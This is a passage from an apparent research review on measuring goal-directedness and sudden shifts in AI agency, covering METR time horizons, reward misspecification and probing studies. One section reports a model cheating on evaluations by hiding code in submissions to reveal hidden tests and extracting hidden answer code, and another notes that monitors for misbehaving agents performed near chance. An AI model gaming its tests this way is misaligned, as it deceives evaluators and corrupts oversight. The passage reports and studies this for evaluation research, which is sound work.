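Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that each one shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that such measures may still be useful. Their conclusion seems too strong for transitions. If an agent's behaviour changes abruptly under every reasonable description of its goal, the change doesn't depend on any one description. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe a similar dispute over whether intelligence is one universal capacity or many, and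 argue that people's often unstated views on this shape how they interpret the evidence.

### What each view predicts

In a clean system, where the engine for pursuing goals is separate from the slot that holds the goal, either could change suddenly. The engine could appear, making the model better at pursuing any goal, or the contents of the slot could change, so that the model uses the same abilities for a different end. Carlsmith notes that people often imagine training making the second change with a tiny adjustment. A tester might miss that change because the model's ability scores could stay the same.

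Switching goals should be slower and easier to notice in a messy system, because training would have to alter many heuristics and patterns of attention. The system's abilities would probably change too. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. One enjoys the work, while the other loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal welfare. The animal lover will probably do the job less well even if he tries hard, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals.

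If models learn goal-directedness as one general ability, persistence and planning should improve on many unrelated tasks at about the same point in training, including tasks unlike any in the training data. If they learn it as a collection of dispositions, different tasks should improve at different times, and the average across tasks should rise smoothly.

Even a jump on many tasks at once would not prove realism. If the tasks all required the same several heuristics, performance on all of them would jump when the model learned the last one. If the model had instead learned a general planner, that planner would be part of the engine, and a model could have one without any standing goal of its own. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found brain activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing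 it explicitly. A network might learn something similar quite suddenly, and reductionists could easily accept this.

A smooth curve would not refute realism either. The network's method for modular addition was a distinct mechanism, yet it took thousands of training steps to form. An internal goal could likewise gain influence over behaviour gradually.

### Agents that learn from reward

This account borrows the idea of quanta from text prediction, where the training text determines how often each skill is useful. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its own actions earn, so what it has already learned affects which situations it meets. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle rarely reaches the later stages of a task, where recovering from errors would be useful. It meets those stages more often as it gets further. Frequency is also a poor guide to usefulness,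 because a skill that an agent uses once per task may determine whether it earns any reward.

Rewarding finished tasks can also make learning speed up sharply. In the example with four required skills, each has its own reliability. If the other three each work 10% of the time, making one skill more reliable by one percentage point raises the success rate by only 0.001 points. If they each work 90% of the time, it raises the rate by 0.73 points. An agent might therefore make almost no progress for a long time and then improve quickly, even if it learns every skill gradually. Language models that have already learned many of the skills from text would reach the period of fast improvement sooner.

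Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested how far the quantization model applies to such agents by studying AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions followed a power law like Zipf's. Positions near the start are the most common because there are few of them and every game passes through some, while each further move multiplies the possibilities. Random play produced a similar law, so the law comes from the structure of the games.

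The order of learning matched the theory. In Connect Four, AlphaZero's networks predicted the winner best from the most common positions, and their loss rose as positions became rarer. This happened even though the common positions are harder. A conventional solver needs far longer to work them out because more of the game remains.

The all-or-nothing prediction did not hold. If each position were a quantum, the loss should be low for all positions up to a certain rarity and high beyond it, but it rose smoothly as positions became rarer. Neumann and Gros think this is because positions aren't independent quanta. They used positions as a stand-in because the real units of skill in a game are so hard to identify.

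The exponents don't fit the quantization model either. In that model, the exponent for network size equals the Zipf exponent minus one. The positions had Zipf exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0 in training, so the model would predict no improvement with size, yet playing strength increased with network size, closely following a power law. This is only a rough check, because playing strength isn't the same as loss. Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the trained agents chose their moves. This changed the Zipf exponent and the exponent for playing strength together, but not in the linear relation that the model predicts for language.

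Results from two other games contradicted the idea that a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one plus others. In checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a board, playing strength rose with network size and then fell. Pieces leave the board in both games. Many different matches therefore end in the same few positions, which become very common. The larger Oware networks predicted the outcome of late positions better than smaller ones did but were worse on openings, which matter more. The largest network improved on openings early in training, then lost some of that skill.

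Neumann and Gros suggest that late positions are easier to retain because their outcomes are nearly settled, while the value of an opening keeps changing as the agent's play changes. This explains only part of the problem, since leaving late positions out of training didn't solve it. But if agents can lose skills as they grow, a jump in goal-directedness might also reverse in larger agents.

### Sudden shifts under the wrong reward

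Some reward-trained agents change their behaviour abruptly as their networks get larger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine rewards that differed from what a designer wanted. The agents controlled simulated traffic, set social distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient or played an Atari game. Within each setting, the researchers varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse by the designer's standard. In four of those five cases, performance dropped suddenly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

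In one case, cars from a side road had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars they controlled, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped these cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

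A change of strategy like this can happen without any sudden gain in ability. Suppose that merging earns 100 points at every network size, while blocking the ramp earns steadily more as size increases, from 90 points to 110. A network that picks the better strategy will switch to blocking once it earns more than 100. Its behaviour changes completely at that size, but its reward doesn't jump. Pan and colleagues report that the reward the agents were trained on also rose quickly at the transitions, so a simple switch of this kind probably doesn't fully explain them.

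The reward was the same at every network size, so the shift doesn't show that larger networks acquired a new goal. They may just have become better at obtaining the reward. But their goal-directedness would seem to collapse if it were measured against the designer's aim of short journeys. The same change in behaviour can therefore count as a gain or a loss, depending on which goal the tester assumes.

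These results are limited evidence for a transition because they compare separately trained networks, all small controllers rather than language models. They are still a reason for caution about relying on tests of smaller systems. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, and every detector they reported in detail performed close to chance on at least one task.

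### What probes found in one agent

If a goal is a distinct structure inside a network, researchers should be able to find it and watch it form. Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Their probes did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They argue that a goal can't be identified from a network's weights because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. However, two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, which makes goals especially hard to find in raw weights.

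Arghal and colleagues instead read the activations of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through text-based grids towards a goal square. They first measured how many of its moves were optimal. The share was 97% on 7 by 7 grids and 79% on 15 by 15 grids, and it fell from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on habits tied to particular layouts. It also solved every grid in which it had to fetch a key to open a door.

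The model's attraction to useless keys seems harder to interpret. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of descriptions of games in its training data. Many separate learned associations would produce such errors, but so might a general planner that mistakenly placed some value on the key.

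The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the activations. A small neural network classified about 70% of the squares correctly, and up to 76% on grids of 11 by 11. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, classified 39% correctly on the same grids. The neural network identified between 83% and 99% of goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two squares off. The probes recovered walls less well.

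The decoded maps help separate mistakes about the world from a failure to pursue the goal. A fully goal-directed agent can still move the wrong way if it is wrong about where the goal is. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

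That figure needs to be compared with a baseline of randomly wrong maps. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a map that was wrong by a square or two at random would also make many bad moves look reasonable. Overall, the decoded maps predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grids did (83% against 87%, averaged over the grid sizes).

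Other probes tested whether the model's plans could be decoded. They predicted its next move correctly 42% of the time before it wrote out its reasoning and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. They rarely recovered longer plans. The best probe predicted the first five moves in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, although routes that continue in one direction are easier to guess than random ones. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but reduced accuracy on the map from about 75% to 60%.

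None of this establishes that the model was using the decoded information as its goal. The prompt stated the goal's location, so a probe could probably find a trace of it in the activations even if that trace had no effect on the next move. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to change the internal record of the goal's location and see whether the agent went to the new place.

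In a first attempt, Arghal and colleagues copied activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else into the original run. Replacing activations one layer at a time had no effect at the positions that the map probes had read. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is nearly the same as giving it a different grid, so it doesn't reveal a separate goal inside the model.

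The failure of the smaller changes doesn't rule out an internal goal either, because the model could store that goal in several places. Arghal and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

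## Task success and time horizons as measures of agency

Most researchers compare the agency of AI models by giving them long tasks and recording how many they finish, and few look for a goal inside the network. Task success is a convenient measure because the task description supplies the goal, a program can often check the result, and the same tasks suit models of any design. Finishing a long task requires persistence, which is part of what people mean by agency, but it also requires ability. Task success measures the two together, and separating them requires a different kind of score.

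### The same errors on two charts

If an agent makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, by the same arithmetic as exact match with independent errors. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e)

For small error rates, this is about 0.69 / e. The table compares it with success on a task of fixed length.

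| Error per step | Length completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 99% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step makes the tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate about ten times longer. On a 100-step task, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, and the next tenfold cut raises it by only 9. A researcher who tested agents only on this task would see them go from almost certain failure to reliable success and then nearly stop improving. A plot of task length on a logarithmic axis would show a straight line, provided the error rate fell by the same factor from each model to the next.

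Sinha and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on such a benchmark, but it multiplies the length of task a model can complete by ten.

The time horizon is better than the task success rate for detecting a transition because it doesn't flatten out near 100% or turn a steady fall in errors into a jump. If the error rate itself fell tenfold in a short stretch of training, the time horizon would rise tenfold in the same stretch.

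### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time.

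The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates or on times from its quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

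success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

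Calculations that assume any mistake is fatal fit only loosely when an agent can notice that a fix has failed and try another. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Better adaptation could come from ability or persistence, and a longer time horizon doesn't show which one increased.

According to the 2025 paper, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. This trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so agency appears to grow smoothly.

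### What one number for a whole suite conceals

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent has an even chance on each one, or that it can reliably do only half of them. METR's figures for GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

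METR's data show the same pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a calculation by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the fall in success on longer tasks therefore occurs because the agent can do a smaller share of them at all.

A smooth rise in average success could come from abrupt gains on single tasks, as in the quantization model, or from gradual gains on each task over several generations of models. To find out which, researchers would have to track single tasks from model to model, running each task enough times on each model.

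A new skill that few tasks require hardly affects the horizon. Suppose a suite has 240 tasks spread evenly over twelve doublings of length, from 15 seconds to 17 hours, with 20 tasks per doubling. An agent then learns a skill that turns five of them from certain failures into certain successes. If the slope of the curve stays the same, the fitted horizon rises by about a quarter of a doubling, or 19%. That is far too little to detect. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Yet the five tasks might be the ones in which an agent has to abandon a failing plan, and such a change would matter to anyone studying goal-directedness.

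The horizon can also make steady progress look sudden, because the time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A family of models that improved at a constant pace would pass through this range quickly, and its horizon would seem to jump.

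### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h minutes:

success(t) = 2^(−t / h)

In this model, an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, so its 50% horizon, h, is also its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

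The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)). Ord gives METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures for two later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Published 80% horizon | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
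| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |

All three published 80% horizons are shorter than predicted. Ord considered the first gap to be within the margin of error, but in February 2026 he gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had been persuaded by another researcher's analysis, which fitted a more flexible curve called a Weibull:

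success(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model, and s sets the timescale. If k is below 1, the chance of failing per minute falls as a task goes on. For every model k was below 1, mostly around 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon only 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For people, k was about 0.37. METR's human testers succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate at twelve hours would have been 0.4%. They may have been better than the models at correcting their mistakes, although Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce a similar curve.

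The value of k hardly changed as models improved. Progress came from changes in the other parameter, which lowered the failure rate by the same factor throughout a task. Taken literally, this would mean that newer agents fail less often but don't cope with long tasks in a new way. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception because it had a long 50% horizon but an average 80% one. He was puzzled to find that its k was ordinary, and suspected noise.

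However, a low ratio doesn't require the failure rate to fall during a task, as Ord acknowledged in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and three hours on the others. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 12.5 minutes and 50% at about 50 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails most of the harder kind, so its successes come mainly from the easier kind and the average failure rate seems to fall.

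The published ratios also depend on how researchers fit the curve. Zhao refitted METR's data and got slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, which correspond to ratios of 0.27 and 0.29. These ratios are much closer to Ord's original prediction, though Zhao's procedure differs from METR's and gives no margin of error for the slopes. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its own fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the 80% horizons changed less, the earlier ratios were too low.

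### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhao shows that no logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is harder than the first, so succeeding twice at the one-hour task is easier than succeeding once at the two-hour task. The curve for two successes should therefore be one doubling of length away from the curve for one success if the failure rate is constant, and less than one doubling away if it rises.

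Zhao estimated this distance for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. It was significantly less than one doubling for all five such models in METR's first data release and for nine of ten in the second. But when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, this held for three of the five models that could be tested, and when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, it held for none of the ten. None of the main analyses put the distance significantly above one doubling, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks.

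The evidence that they rise is tentative. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics but reports having checked it. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that runs are independent. Any shared cause of failure would make the distance look too short. Even if the result holds, it could mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. To settle this, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

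The running-sum task used by Sinha and colleagues comes close to such a test. They use the term "self-conditioning" for the tendency of earlier errors to cause later ones, and found that making models larger did not reduce it. Letting models reason before answering did reduce it, and also let them carry out much longer tasks in a single turn.

Self-conditioning, in which each mistake makes the next more likely, matters only on tasks where an agent can still recover from a mistake. If one mistake ruins the task, the agent has already failed. Where recovery is possible, training models to reason before acting could let them complete much longer tasks without making the models larger. In a series of models ordered by release date, this would look like a jump in agency. It's unclear how large the effect is on METR's tasks, since METR wouldn't count a series of simple additions as one long task.

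### When the scoring decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with such runs:

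| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of four and a half doublings. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

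How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on which goal the score assumes, as it did for the traffic agents of Pan and colleagues. An agent that finds a way into the hidden tests is pursuing a pass mark with some determination, but the same run is a failure if the goal is to solve the task as instructed. The measured horizon can therefore change when only the model's willingness to cheat has changed. Under METR's usual rule, a model that started to take forbidden shortcuts on long tasks could score lower than its predecessor while being just as able to do the tasks honestly. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so two laboratories might measure different horizons for the same model.

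Partial credit also made progress look more gradual in a 32-step cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute reported on in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, so the ability seems to appear with that model if only full completions count. But an older model already averaged 16 steps, so much of the progress measured in steps came earlier.

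Very different agents could have that average. An agent with the same 95% or so chance of success at every step would average 16 steps and finish the whole exercise in about 22% of attempts. An agent that always got stuck after step 16 would have the same average but never finish. The first agent would only need to make fewer mistakes, and a tester could forecast its progress from its error rate. The second would need to learn a skill it lacks, and might jump from 16 steps to many more as soon as it did. A tester could tell the two apart by recording where each attempt ended.

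### At the edge of the test suite

A suite of tasks can't measure a model that solves nearly all of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, a model two months older, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest, leaving few to set an upper limit. Because the lower end of the interval is below the estimate for GPT-5.2, what looked like a sudden acceleration in progress may have been no jump at all. METR now regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

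Adding harder tasks helps, but it also changes what the horizon measures. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite. Most of the new figures were within the old confidence intervals, but a chart that combined results from both suites could show a jump caused only by the change in tasks. In September, METR (2026) used only five tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5. One was a restricted version of a competition in AI research and development, and another was a set of conceptual arguments.

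*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, contains the newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In most of METR's earlier tasks, the instructions defined success, so a longer horizon was not evidence that a model had become better at deciding what to do.

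Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizon also exaggerates what agents can do in ordinary work. Using data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use, he estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of the gap may come from differences in how people estimate task length. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times faster. He also adjusted his figure for OpenAI upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For detecting a transition, the difference in growth matters more than the gap itself. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations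 from METR's chart predicted. If he is right, progress on self-contained tasks and progress in everyday work happen at different rates, and a jump in one may not appear in the other.

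## Scores that separate goal-directedness from ability

Success rates and time horizons mix ability with goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-ability return − random return)

The return is the total reward an agent earns on a task, averaged over attempts. The random return is what it would earn by choosing actions at random, and the full-ability return is the most any agent with the same abilities could earn. An agent that does only as well as chance scores 0. One that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it doesn't solve the task. A negative score means the agent did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

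### Estimating what a model could have done

Researchers can observe the actual return and simulate the random one, but they have to infer the full-ability return. Everitt and colleagues infer it from how well a model does on parts of the task. In Information Gathering, the simplest of their four tasks, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement of a block's height has an error with a standard deviation of 10% of that height, so averaging four measurements halves the typical error.

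In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate an agent that measures just as accurately during the larger task. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.8 cm high and the simulation draws errors of +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2 cm from the recorded ones. The blocks then appear to be 9.1, 7.7 and 8.0 cm high. The simulated agent picks the first and third, and its tower is 16.8 cm high instead of the possible 17.0. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the full-ability return.

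The other tasks work similarly but have more parts. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The researchers test separately how many arrangements it can list, how accurately it calculates the tower heights and how well it picks the best arrangement. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers. The environment replaces an action with a random one 20% of the time and also has a 20% chance of inserting an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the Combined task, the model isn't told the heights, so it has to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

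In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds for each, which varied the test and not the model's training. They left out attempts that had not finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of these came from the smaller models, so leaving them out may have raised those models' scores.

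Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task could be due to chance. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of the five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but then built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

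Conversation length doesn't seem to explain most of the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they attempted the whole task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception on the Combined task with four or more blocks. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of the full-ability return. The shortfall may also come from a competing aim, since developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which may discourage careful measuring.

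The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, it also broadly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The ranking broadly matched how many readings they took when measuring was the whole task, too, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. However, the tasks share subtasks, so an error in estimating one ability would affect a model's score on several tasks. The researchers would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

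The study can't show whether goal-directedness grows gradually or suddenly. The eight models come from three developers and differ in much more than size, so they don't form a series, and the researchers didn't test any checkpoints from partway through training.

### When ability and effort change at different times

If the full-ability and random returns stay the same, the score rises in proportion to the actual return. It would therefore show a sudden change in how fully a model uses its existing abilities in longer tasks. It becomes harder to interpret when those abilities change too. In this example, the random return is 0:

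| Stage of training | Actual return | Full-ability return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new skill | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Just after it | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Once the model uses it fully | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

A chart of the score would show a sharp loss of goal-directedness followed by a recovery, although the model was getting better at the task throughout. The drop to 0.6 is correct under the definition, because the model earns only 60% of what it could. But the drop comes from a sudden increase in the model's ability, and doesn't mean that the model gives up sooner or tries less hard than before.

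A model can score lower for goal-directedness because it is better at one part of a task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they scored lower. Publishing the actual and full-ability returns alongside the score would show which return had changed when the score changed.

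The score is also unstable when the full-ability return is close to the random return. In Information Gathering, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm high on average. The best possible tower averages 16.25 cm with three blocks and 17.5 cm with five, assuming all block heights between 5 and 10 cm are equally likely. With three blocks, the score range from 0 to 1 therefore covers at most 1.25 cm of height, and each millimetre changes the score by at least 0.08.

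The range is even narrower for a model that measures badly. If its full-ability return is 15.2 cm and its actual return is 15.1 cm, it scores 0.5, but an error of a millimetre in the actual return would change the score to 0 or 1. When a model has no relevant ability, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. The scores of early checkpoints could therefore swing widely and then settle as ability grew, which might look like a transition even if ability and effort had both grown gradually.

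Applying the score to tasks with all-or-nothing rewards could create another false jump. Suppose a random agent never completes a ten-stage task, and a model is 90% as reliable at each stage during the full task as when tested on that stage alone. If failures are independent, its score is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. At 95% the score is 0.60, and at 99% it is 0.90. A steady increase in this relative reliability would look like a steep rise in goal-directedness, because of the same compounding that affects exact match. Tower height largely avoids this problem because a slightly worse choice of blocks usually makes the tower only a little shorter.

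The ability tests also take effort, which is a more serious problem for detecting transitions. If a model suddenly starts taking 20 readings of each block instead of five, both in the measuring test and in the larger task, its actual and full-ability returns both rise. The score could then stay the same even though the model has become much more persistent. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks, but they also use the number of readings in the measuring test as an alternative sign of goal-directedness. In this example, that number would quadruple even if the main score stayed the same.

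The method also needs tasks that divide into parts researchers can test separately. Arghal and colleagues found that language models, including leading ones, often retraced their steps in partially visible grids. The researchers couldn't easily tell whether this came from limited ability or a failure to pursue the goal, so they used fully visible grids instead.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

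*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines goal-directedness in terms of prediction, drawing on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a supposed goal helps to predict what an agent does.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome according to how well it satisfies the supposed goal. A policy is the probability with which an agent takes each action in each situation. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, the researchers find the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. Together, these policies describe agents that pursue the goal with every degree of success, without assuming any other pattern in their behaviour. The score measures how much better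 the best of them predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does:

MEG = highest average, over policies in the set, of the sum over decisions of [ln(probability the policy gave to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions available)]

For a single decision, every policy in the set has the same form:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The policy chooses at random when β = 0. As β rises, it picks the best action more reliably. A negative β makes it favour the worst action.

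In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end or the other. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time (β = ln 2), and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always turns right would score 0, although its behaviour is completely predictable, because assuming that it wants the cheese doesn't help to predict where it goes.

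If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability q, the score is ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q):

| Moves towards the cheese | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The score changes continuously but unevenly. Going from 90% to 100% raises it about 16 times as much as going from 50% to 60%. A mouse that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to improve faster towards the end.

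### Whether a small change in behaviour can make the score jump

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores. For example, a maze might fork into two equally rewarding corridors, each with ten two-way choices, and an agent might always choose correctly in the left corridor but at random in the right one. The agent scores 6.9 if it always goes left at the fork and 0 if it always goes right. These two policies differ only at the fork, yet the gap between their scores grows without limit as the corridors get longer.

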